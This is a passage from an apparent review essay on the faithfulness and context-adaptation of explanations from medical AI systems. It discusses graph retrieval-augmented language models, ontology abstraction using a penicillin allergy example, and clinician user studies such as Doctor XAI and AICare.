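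Medical projects usually check instead whether the retrieved evidence supports the text. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 healthcare studies, 27 of which used graphs. Forty-one of the 157 made this check, which the review calls "grounding and faithfulness". The sentence "amoxicillin is a penicillin" passes whenever the graph contains the fact, even if the model would have given the same answer without that fact. Only nine studies tested what happens when evidence conflicts.

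In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) removed facts from a medical graph that a language model had built from a collection of medical articles. For each exam question, the software finds the shortest path between the concepts in the question, turns it into text and adds it to the prompt. It then removes one concept, relation or whole link at a time and asks the question again.

The worked example concerns a baby born without kidneys. This caused a shortage of amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. The question is whether to classify the condition as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path connects the lung problem to the lack of fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension, a circulatory disorder in newborns.

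| Change to the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | An association |
| Remove the concept "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" | A sequence |
| Remove the relation "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| Remove the link from pulmonary hypertension to the lack of fluid | An association |

The software then tells the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question. Balanos and colleagues present this as a successful explanation but do not mention that the original answer is wrong. Doctors call such a chain of defects, each caused by the one before, a sequence. The graph path seems to have led the model to the wrong answer, and the model answered correctly when the path was damaged.

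In a way the explanation worked, because it named the concept that was doing the harm. But a user who read that this condition "had the biggest impact on the result" would probably take it as support for the answer. Removing a concept can also be a crude method, because it leaves a broken phrase in the path, such as "is risk factor for" with nothing after it. The answer may have changed because of the broken phrase rather than the missing medicine.

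Across two sets of exam questions, removing whole links had the most effect. On the larger set, the paper attributes 57 of 128 examples to links, 41 to concepts and 30 to relations. Because these counts add up to all 128, they show which kind of removal mattered more, but not how often a removal made no difference. Without that rate, we can't tell how often the model needed the graph.

In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) criticise KGRAG-Ex for not measuring the quality of its explanations and propose a score. They remove part of the graph, generate a new answer, and measure how much its meaning differs from the original answer's, using the cosine similarity of vectors that represent the two texts. This score does not reliably distinguish changes of substance from changes of wording. "Do not give amoxicillin" and "give amoxicillin" share most of their words and could get similar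 vectors, while a harmless rewording of the first could score as a larger change.

The study checked the scores against a list of the graph parts that most resembled the answer. Resemblance is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a fact can look relevant without having affected the answer. The tests used small models on stories and trivia, so the method has yet to be tested in medicine.

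*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 general-knowledge questions. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched the correct answer.

| Facts in the prompt | Model may also use its own knowledge | Model must use only the facts provided |
|---|---|---|
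| Correct facts | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| No facts | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Facts from an unrelated question | 0.231 | 0.005 |

The scores are best compared within each column, because the two instructions also asked for different answer formats. Removing the correct facts changed many answers, so the models were using them. When the models could fall back on their own knowledge, giving them unrelated facts was only slightly worse than giving them none, and it made no difference for two of the six models.

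Canedo also kept the few facts needed to reach the answer and replaced the others in the prompt with unrelated facts. The average score changed by 0.003. This is a problem for any explanation that consists of the retrieved facts, because a prompt may hold 50 of them and most can be irrelevant to the answer. *GraphMed-LT* (2025), a medical system, showed a similar pattern. When its developers corrupted a fifth of the facts, wrong relations reduced accuracy most and irrelevant retrieved facts reduced it least.

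Models can also follow false medical evidence too readily. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real treatment in clinical trial questions and the accompanying trial reports with a made-up word, another medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as they had with the real treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. In its reasoning, one model described a SIM card as perhaps "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material.

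The evidence in that study was text, but a false link in a graph reaches the model as text too. *HealthContradict* (2025), which used contradictory health documents, also found that incorrect passages made medical answers worse, including those of GPT-4o. An explanation that repeats such evidence can be faithful and still wrong, like the alert that listed azithromycin as a penicillin. But the alert would make that mistake every time, whereas a language model might follow the graph for one patient and its training for the next.

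### Whether graph retrieval still reduces errors

Developers often argue that graph retrieval improves accuracy as well as explanation, since reliable facts in the prompt should prevent mistakes. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested the accuracy claim with PrimeKG and four OpenAI models of increasing strength. An agent searched the graph for each question and added what it found to the prompt.

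| Questions | GPT-4.1 nano alone | With graph | GPT-5.2 alone | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing style (MedQA) | 71.3% | 72.7% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Invented drugs and diseases | 23.3% | 98.7% | 21.3% | 100% |

The graph made no clear difference to any of the four models' scores on the licensing questions, although 82% of the searches returned something. On questions about invented facts, which no model could have learned in training, scores rose from about chance to nearly perfect. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph software, so the first result went against their interest. The questions about invented facts were designed so that the graph contained the answers, so the second result shows more about whether models can answer from the graph than about how well they would do in a hospital.

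The researchers looked for a realistic case in 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026. The models answered about 84% of the questions correctly without the graph, apparently because drug names contain clues. For example, a name ending in "-trelvir" suggests a COVID-19 treatment. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, for which the models answered correctly in only one of 12 attempts without the graph.

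If GPT-5.2 does equally well with and without PrimeKG, the retrieved facts probably did not decide most of its answers, and it is doubtful that an explanation presenting them as the reason is faithful. Equal scores could also mean that the graph corrected some answers and made a similar number wrong. The answers about invented drugs must have come from the graph. Explanations from a public medical graph are therefore least credible on common textbook questions, where they are also most likely to sound right.

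Results for text retrieval are similarly divided. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found only small and inconsistent gains on biomedical questions, though it tested five open-weight models and none of the leading commercial ones. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) used questions about unusual cases that guidelines do not cover, and found that a single retrieved report raised GPT-5.2's score from 56.0 to 77.0. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which have probably learned more of what is in public graphs but cannot have learned a hospital's private records or a guideline published last week.

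A graph may also add little once a system can retrieve text. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) reports a Mayo Clinic study in which Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 250 questions of the kind patients ask after surgery. Three clinicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer, judged 96.8% of answers correct with text and graph together, 94.8% with text alone and 56.0% with the graph alone. The difference between the combined and text-only systems amounts to five questions and could be due to chance. For 112 of the 250 questions, the combined system had fallen back on the text-only answer.

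The researchers in that study extracted a simple graph from the same document, and they expect that linking it to an established medical ontology would improve it. One problem was vocabulary, since a patient who asks about "a glass of wine" may not use any word in the graph. The researchers did not test Gemini without retrieval, so the study cannot show how many errors retrieval prevented. The two better systems each handled only 75% of the emergency questions correctly.

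Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's most useful result for explanation came from a fixed query that looks up the answer in the graph without a language model. It answered every question correctly in a test that mixed textbook facts with invented ones. A hospital could use such a query to find the answer and a language model only to put it into words. The looked-up fact would then be the actual reason for the answer, and changing the fact would change the answer. This works only when the answer is a fact that somebody has put in the graph, such as which drug treats a disease. It can't make predictions like those in the Emory study, because no graph records whether a particular patient will have pneumonia at the next visit.

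## Adapting an explanation to the patient's case and the reader

An allergy alert made only of facts looked up in a graph, such as "amoxicillin is a penicillin", gives the same explanation to a dentist, an allergy specialist and the patient, whether the patient's earlier reaction was a mild rash or anaphylactic shock. A context-aware explanation changes with the situation in which someone needs it.

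That situation includes the patient's condition, which software can take from the record. Anna had hives, and nobody has tested her since. It also includes the clinical decision. Before a dental procedure, azithromycin can easily replace amoxicillin, so the dentist mainly needs the name of an alternative. If Anna had a serious infection for which a penicillin worked much better than the alternatives, her physician would need to know how strong the evidence for the allergy was. Finally, the situation includes what the reader knows. The dentist knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin and Anna may not, but software can't find this in her record or the order.

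### A kidney risk and a diabetes guideline

In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the first two parts. Their prototype predicts whether a patient newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. They chose the reader in advance and, after interviews, designed the prototype for primary care physicians, especially those with less experience.

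The software produces an explanation in four steps:

1. A neural network calculates a risk from the patient's age group, sex and past diagnoses. In the published screenshot the risk is 66.35%.
2. SHAP, the method that ECKO also used, estimates how much each input contributed to that number. One of the inputs is essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure.
3. A template turns the input into a question, "What can be done for patients with essential hypertension?"
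4. A language model searches the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline for a passage that answers it.

The passage in the screenshot lists what doctors should consider when they set targets for blood sugar, blood pressure and lipids. Any other patient with hypertension could get the same passage, because the software tailors the choice of question to the patient more than it tailors the answer.

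Only the second step concerns how the network made its prediction. The network never received the guideline, so the passage cannot be a reason for the 66.35%. The passage gives advice about a condition the network gave weight to. A doctor may want that advice, but could take it as support for the 66.35% when the two appear side by side.

The predicted risk of 66.35% needs supporting context because the network performed poorly. Its AUROC was 0.587, while two other networks the researchers tried reached about 0.68. They chose this one partly because it caught 97.7% of the patients who went on to develop kidney disease, but only 13.9% of the patients it flagged did so. They also counted its high Brier score of 0.621 in its favour, although lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so giving every patient a risk of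 50% would score 0.25. A doctor therefore shouldn't read 66.35% as the patient's chance of kidney disease, even with good context around it.

Joining several pieces of context can also introduce mistakes. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the system and includes its answers for one patient. When asked whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes drugs, would suit this patient, the system answered that the patient would probably tolerate them, because the drugs slow diabetic kidney disease and the patient's predicted kidney risk is 0.83. But a drug that slows kidney disease can still cause side effects that a patient can't tolerate.

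### How well the software found guideline passages

Ontologies helped with the search. The main language model, BERT, sometimes matched words while ignoring their medical meaning, and it returned a sentence about dementia for a question about an abdominal hernia. Chari and colleagues therefore added a program that classifies terms as diseases, drugs or other types. They also used SNOMED CT to count the steps in the hierarchy between the disease in the question and the disease in the passage. A passage about a broader disease could count as an answer, so a question about asthma could draw on advice about respiratory diseases.

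The table shows two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean average precision is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the list, and the other score is based only on the first answer.

| Questions | Score | BERT alone | BERT with medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 about diseases | Mean average precision | 0.390 | 0.438 |
| | Precision of first answer | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| 6 about drugs | Mean average precision | 0.757 | 0.821 |
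| | Precision of first answer | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| 12 about diseases, with answers a clinician had checked | Mean average precision | 0.267 | 0.296 |
| | Precision of first answer | 0.363 | 0.296 |

Adding medical knowledge improved the list as a whole but not the first answer, the one a busy doctor is most likely to read. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried several ways of adding the knowledge and reported the best one for each model.

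BERT dates from 2018, and current language models would presumably find the right passages far more often, but they couldn't find passages that aren't in the guideline. About two-thirds of the guideline's disease mentions concerned endocrine, nutritional and metabolic disorders, while the patients also had skin, lung and joint problems.

The software adapts more closely to the patient when a question includes a laboratory value, because rules check whether that value falls within the range in the guideline passage. For example, the guideline suggests considering insulin early when A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is above 10%. In 18 tests, the rules made three mistakes, each time accepting a passage whose range did not include the value.

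### What four clinicians asked for

Chari and colleagues showed the dashboard to four clinicians in separate sessions. Each clinician reviewed three high-risk patients' cases, thinking aloud while a researcher clicked where they asked. Only one clinician gave feedback on the 2021 version, and that clinician had also advised on its design. None of the sessions compared the dashboard with a version without the guideline passages, so they provide evidence of what clinicians want but not of what helps them.

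All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guideline. Most wanted the dashboard to separate risk factors that could be changed from fixed ones such as age. They asked whether any of the suggested drugs were contraindicated and whether the patient's current drugs could harm the kidneys. They also wanted laboratory results over time. In a later summary of this work, Chari reports that clinicians wanted explanations to focus on action. The prototype could not yet identify changeable factors or suggest specific ways to lower the risk. By the researchers' count, it covered six of the twelve topics that came up.

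I would expect most doctors to share this preference, but it is risky to satisfy it from a list of important features.

SHAP measures how an input affects the prediction, not how it affects the kidneys. "Other skin disorders" was among the important features for the 20 patients from whom the researchers drew their examples. Clearing up a rash might lower a later prediction without affecting the kidneys. Advice about what to change has to come from evidence about treatments, which is a good reason to show the guideline separately from the feature list.

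One clinician asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease. It may not, and the network may have picked up a coincidence. Software that looks for a guideline passage for every feature could make such a coincidence look medically justified. Another clinician was surprised to learn of a connection between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in patients with diabetes. That is a sign of interest, but nobody tested what the clinician had learned or whether it was relevant to the kidney risk.

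The explanation a doctor would need also depended on the decision. In discussions with a clinical expert, the researchers concluded that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time wants to know what is causing the risk, but at a return visit may care more about how the risk has changed and whether treatment is working.

### Moving up and down the hierarchy

The panel also asked how haemorrhoids were linked to the circulatory system. The dashboard had grouped diagnoses under broader headings and put haemorrhoids, which are swollen veins, under "diseases of the circulatory system". Replacing a concept with a more general one is called abstraction, and the reverse is refinement. This abstraction was correct, but a doctor who read only the heading would probably think of the heart.

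A heading can also be too broad to be useful. Of the 20 example patients, 17 had a disease of the circulatory system. All 20 had diabetes, so they all came under the heading of endocrine, nutritional, metabolic or immune disorders.

Whether an abstraction keeps a statement true depends on the statement as well as the hierarchy. Every amoxicillin is a penicillin, but only some statements about amoxicillin carry over to penicillins:

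| Specific statement | General statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is allergic to amoxicillin | Anna is allergic to a penicillin | Yes |
| Anna has taken amoxicillin | Anna has taken a penicillin | Yes |
| Anna is not allergic to amoxicillin | Anna is not allergic to any penicillin | No |
| Amoxicillin is safe for Anna | All penicillins are safe for Anna | No |

In the notation of description logic, with ¬ for "not", if *A* ⊑ *B* then

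∃*r*.*A* ⊑ ∃*r*.*B*, but ¬∃*r*.*B* ⊑ ¬∃*r*.*A*

so a negative statement can move down the hierarchy but not up. Software that swaps in a broader term wherever it finds a narrower one will sometimes produce a false and dangerous sentence.

The first row is a sound abstraction. It is also faithful in the allergy alert, because the rule applies to anyone allergic to a penicillin. It can still mislead a reader who takes "a penicillin" to mean every penicillin.

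The 2021 diabetes prototype overgeneralized about a class of drugs. One answer described GLP-1 receptor agonists as a family as having a neutral effect on cardiovascular events. The next answer recommended those "with demonstrated cardiovascular disease benefit", so the first can't be true of the whole family.

Refining a general statement requires information that the statement lacks. For example, "Anna is allergic to a penicillin" doesn't identify which penicillin caused the hives. A system needs to store the specific drug to show it to a specialist who asks for more detail, and it can always derive the class from the drug.

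### The heart-attack example

The lay explanation in Confalonieri and Guizzardi's heart-attack example uses abstraction twice. It replaces asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment with "high blood pressure", and 89% with "high". The first replacement relies on the toy ontology's false definition of high blood pressure, which is in effect:

HighBloodPressure ≡ Asymptomatic ⊓ Upsloping

The sign ≡ means the two sides always apply to the same cases. A reasoner cannot detect the mistake if nothing in the ontology contradicts it. A patient might then check their blood pressure at home, get a normal reading and decide the warning was wrong.

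The same ontology lists "asymptomatic" as a type of chest pain. Moving one step up the hierarchy would therefore replace "asymptomatic" with "chest pain", although in heart disease data "asymptomatic" normally means that the patient has no chest pain.

The second replacement is not false in the same way, since most people would call 89% high, but the reader can't recover the number from the word. The ontology's example scale counts everything from 0 to 50% as low. Few patients would call an even chance of a heart attack low, and a treatment that cut the risk from 45% to 5% would appear to do nothing.

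### How short an explanation can be

Confalonieri and Guizzardi defend simplification with the example of explaining an atom as a tiny solar system, which helps beginners even though its details are wrong. However, a beginner in physics rarely has to act on that picture, while a patient may decide whether to take a drug based on an explanation.

A short medical explanation should at least be true, and it shouldn't leave out anything that would change the reader's decision. "You are allergic to a penicillin" is probably enough for Anna to warn her next dentist, but it isn't enough for the specialist who has to choose which drugs to test.

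To choose the level of explanation, a system needs information about what the reader is trying to decide, which terms they understand and how much of the reasoning they want. A job title taken from a login is only a rough guide. In the heart-attack example, the expert gets more detail than the lay reader, yet participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested giving more detail to less experienced doctors. Both approaches are reasonable because "detail" can mean technical terms or extra steps, and a junior doctor may want steps that a specialist would skip. A single setting from simple to detailed can't meet both needs. The system also has to use words that patients know, and lay vocabularies exist for this purpose.

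In the same study, participants often ruled out other diagnoses when they wrote their own explanations, but experts gave low scores to explanations of that kind, so knowing how readers explain things themselves is not enough to decide which explanation to give them. Readers who know the background may not want less detail, either. In Study VII, people who had just watched a video about the subject opened as many steps of the proof as before.

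It may be safer to let readers choose how much detail to see. The software could start with a short, true statement and let them open the specific drug, the date of the reaction and the original note. The software then wouldn't have to guess about the reader, but readers would have to notice that something is missing.

### Tests of adapted explanations

In the largest test, a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians, some alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium dangerously also showed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). Others had only the usual text. For high-risk patients, physicians followed 15.3% of the alerts with lab results and 16.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% and 18.6%, a statistically significant difference. Seeing the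 lab results may have reassured physicians about normal-risk patients, which would be sensible, but it didn't make them more careful with high-risk patients.

Another approach adapts which alerts appear. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) suggests that clinicians ignore most interaction warnings because the warnings don't fit the patient's situation. It presents rules that check the patient's record before showing a warning. A Dutch trial tailored alerts to the setting in nine intensive care units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, specialists had judged only 62% of the potential alerts clinically relevant. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software showed only the high-risk alerts. This is a better result than the potassium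 trial's, but it came from removing alerts, not from explaining them differently.

Fewer studies test adaptation to the reader. In *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*, Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) matched the software's communication to clinicians' level of expertise. Simbo AI, a software vendor, says the study compared usual and adapted communication among 52 clinicians and found gains in accuracy and less mental fatigue. The adaptation changed the tone, which was either assertive or suggestive, so the study did not test moving up or down a concept hierarchy.

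*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a fixed dashboard with an assistant that answered the reader's own questions about the same model. It recruited ten health professionals and students but had to exclude half of them, leaving too few to settle which works better. Outside medicine, *Mind the Prompt* (2026) had language models adapt explanations of task plans to different kinds of reader. Participants tended to understand the adapted versions better than the initial ones, but in a construction example they recognised the intended kind of reader only about half the time.

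Two studies of clinicians had different results on whether experience is a useful basis for adapting explanations. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians with up to five years' experience finished tasks about 32% faster with the software, although there was no significant change across all participants. The researchers concluded that one design would not suit everyone, but they didn't test an adapted one. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians different amounts of explanation for breast cancer advice. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis, and neither outcome depended on the clinicians' experience. A study this small could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives designers little reason to assume that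 a doctor's years in practice predict how much explanation they need.

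## What clinicians do with the explanations they see

Researchers rarely find out what clinicians do with explanations, because few show them to clinicians. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites two reviews of research on explainable AI. In one, almost 60% of 512 articles included no evaluation, and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the relevant field. In the other, about 20% of more than 300 papers tested explanations on users.

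Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, collected the medical studies that did evaluate explainable AI with users. They searched five databases in May 2024, found 274 papers on healthcare and kept 82 user studies. Of the papers they rejected, 84 had no evaluation with users. The 82 studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

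Counting the studies that the review lists under each heading gives these totals:

| What the researchers measured | Studies out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 29 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 27 |
| Whether the explanation contained what the user expected | 25 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 18 |
| Reliance on the system | 2 |
| Whether the stated reasons matched the model's reasoning | 1 |

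Only one study, then, asked about faithfulness. An explanation that contains what the user expected is plausible, and 25 studies measured that.

Seven of the 82 studies used a knowledge graph, either in the model or to produce the explanation. The review has no category for ontologies, so some studies that used an ontology may be under other headings. Of the seven, the review lists one under task performance, none under reliance, and three under "explanation power". Explanation power means whether the explanation can get the user to accept the prediction, which is good only when the prediction is right.

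### Doctor XAI and the weight of advice

Doctor XAI uses the ICD-9 hierarchy to explain a neural network's predictions. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) tested it on healthcare workers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 28: 20 nurses, five doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher.

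Each participant looked at a patient's past diagnoses and estimated the percentage chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, then saw the network's prediction and estimated it again. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an added explanation, and the researchers varied the order. The explanation showed the patient's diagnoses as dots. Blue dots were diagnoses that had influenced the network, and yellow dots were missing diagnoses that would have changed its prediction. A short text summarised the reasons.

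The main measure was the weight of advice:

WoA = |*F* − *I*| / |*A* − *I*|

*I* is the initial estimate, *F* is the final one and *A* is the advice. The network predicted only "yes" or "no", so the researchers counted "yes" as 100%. Suppose a nurse estimates 40% at first and 58% after seeing a "yes". The nurse has moved 18 of the 60 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 18/60, or 0.3. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The formula divides by zero for anyone who starts at 100%, so the researchers excluded two people.

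The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one. The difference was statistically significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two scores (*T* = 32.5, *p* = 0.002). A median of 0 means that at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction.

The explanation therefore affected participants' estimates, but their stated trust in the system (*p* = 0.881), change in confidence (*p* = 0.869) and intention to use it (*p* = 0.076) did not differ significantly between the two versions. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed the effect. Many participants were unhappy with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but found that it "took a lot of time to interpret and synthesise".

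### What the trial could not show

For the trial, Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients whose heart attacks the network had correctly predicted, so that its accuracy would not complicate the comparison. Moving towards the advice was therefore always an improvement. A participant who believed any advice that came with an explanation would have done as well as one who checked the reasons carefully, so the trial could not detect over-reliance. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this and connect their result with earlier findings that clinicians rely too much on automated advice.

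The formula also ignores the direction of a change. A nurse who found the explanation absurd and dropped from 40% to 22% would score 0.3 too. The medians do not show how many people did this, if any.

The ontology's contribution is even less certain. Participants saw either an explanation made with ICD-9 or no explanation, so the trial can't show whether the hierarchy helped or whether any set of highlighted diagnoses would have had the same effect. The trial also didn't include a meaningless explanation, such as randomly coloured dots, to measure how much of the effect came from merely seeing an explanation.

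One nurse said that doctors in the department were keen to send patients home, and that a tool like this could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital. The researchers had not tested this use. An unfaithful explanation could do more harm here, because the nurse would be using it to persuade someone who had not seen the rest of the screen.

### More participants and a new screen

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues report the same experiment with 41 participants, including 11 doctors and 26 nurses, in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without (*p* = 0.003). Several participants' comments are identical to those in the first paper, and the mix of professions fits the original 28 people plus 13 new ones. This looks like an extension of the first trial, so it shouldn't count as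 independent confirmation.

Participants complained about the ICD codes, the part of the explanation that came most directly from the ontology. "The ICD codes are confusing," one wrote, and others asked for fewer codes and more ordinary language. The screen already included some text, which a program had generated from the rules of Doctor XAI's decision tree. In one example, the reasons given for a predicted heart attack are a past coronary angioplasty (a procedure to widen the heart's arteries), narrowed coronary arteries, and the lack of a diagnosis of diabetic nerve damage at the last visit. Doctors would accept the first two reasons. The third is also a condition in the tree, but it is hard to see why the lack of that diagnosis would make a heart attack more likely.

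To make the text easier to read, the program rounds the numbers in the rules, but this makes the text less faithful to the tree. For example, if a rule requires a diagnosis within the last three visits, the program may write only "was diagnosed at least once", which would also be true of a diagnosis from ten years ago.

The redesigned screen starts with a sentence that names the diseases without their codes. A doctor who wants more can open a timeline of the relevant diagnoses and then the full history, where the codes appear only when the doctor points at a dot. This seems a sensible response to the complaints, but no clinicians tested it. Ten members of the research team, none with a medical background, compared the two screens and found the new one easier to use, though one found the terminology too technical. Participants had also asked how reliable the advice was, but the team could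 not add this because the network gave no measure of uncertainty.

### Explanations that physicians would not repeat

The eight physicians in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* also wanted to know how reliable the predictions were. They worked at two German hospitals and reviewed ten real cases in which a patient had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological origin. The predictions came from a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. The researchers had arranged its 36 variables by hand into risk factors, diseases and symptoms, so it contained some structured medical knowledge but did not use an ontology.

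After making their own diagnosis, the physicians rated three explanations of each case. The simplest named two features that supported the diagnosis. The second described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons to rule out the alternatives. The physicians found the simplest one the most comprehensible and most plausible. But most gave all three low ratings when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

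In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about the quality of the explanations or the certainty of the predictions. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for clear and ambiguous cases. Their own explanations often described a case as typical of a diagnosis, which none of the software's templates could express.

The ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness because of how the researchers built the simplest explanation. They used LIME to find the two features that had most influenced the prediction. If medical experts had not listed one of these features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature from the list. This made the explanation more plausible but less faithful. If the network had diagnosed epilepsy because of an irrelevant detail, the physician would have seen a plausible medical reason instead and had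 no cause for suspicion.

The cases also left little room for the explanations to improve diagnoses. In eight of the ten, all the physicians had already made the correct diagnosis. They did not make a second diagnosis after reading the explanations, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have led anyone to a better or worse one.

### Five-second windows

Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital wanted a way to check the software's output more than an account of how it worked. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a development team for 18 months whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the model with nine infants. It used no ontology or knowledge graph.

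The developers first asked the clinicians what kind of explanation they wanted, but the clinicians could not say. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The model gave the first infant a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. It also gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs, and one of them asked to see the information the model had used.

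The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about another infant. The one who had noticed signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second part of the video until the other two saw them too. This gave the developers the idea for a graph showing the predicted risk for every five-second window. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, mostly because of the end of the video, the clinicians watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist. They knew this can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

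The eighth infant was the most useful test. The model predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to follow the child more closely.

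The graph is faithful in a narrow sense, since it consists of the model's own outputs. But it shows only the times at which the model predicted a higher risk, and the clinicians supplied the reason. The model may have responded to the clenched fist or to something else in the same five seconds, such as a change in the light. Clinicians who find a medical sign in that part of the video could easily credit the model with detecting it.

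Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians came to trust the system because they could compare its output with their own judgement. The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but one developer said afterwards that the output had convinced them, rather than explainable AI. The clinicians did not compare the graph side by side with a detailed explanation. The hospital allowed the team to show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and the study does not report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy. The study shows how clinicians used the graph, but not whether they were right to rely on the model.

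The equivalent of the five-second graph for an allergy alert would be a link to the clinic note that recorded the hives. A physician could then judge the evidence for the allergy instead of reading why amoxicillin counts as a penicillin.

### AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes AICare, a system that also lets clinicians inspect the evidence but does not use an ontology. It predicts the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman pregnant with more than one baby will give birth too early. The screen graphs the predicted risk from visit to visit and lists the measurements that contributed most to it. Clicking a measurement adds its history to the graph. A language model writes a short recommendation.

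Sixteen clinicians each assessed five cases with AICare and five without it, but the researchers compared accuracy for only eight of them, all from one hospital. These eight were right in 29 of 40 assessments with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .619). The model alone was right in 80% of the cases, so the clinicians would probably have scored higher by copying its answers.

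The average also combines a rise in accuracy among the five senior clinicians, from 56% to 80%, with a fall among the three junior ones, from 73.3% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, so both may be noise. If the fall is real, it is worrying, because the junior clinicians also reported a clear drop in workload when they used AICare. Across the whole study, reported workload fell (*p* = .023) and confidence in the diagnosis rose (*p* = .018), but there was no good evidence that the clinicians' assessments improved.

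In screen recordings from 12 participants, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, and juniors 0.6 times. The researchers think the seniors were testing the system's logic while the juniors used its summary to organise their own analysis. Only three of the 12 were juniors, so this is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports differences between individuals as its main result. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The model did not use an ontology, and its explanations showed parts of earlier images that resembled parts of the current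 one.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when the clinicians saw the model's estimates (*p* = 0.008). It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw explanations, but this change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.6). Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could also account for a small improvement.

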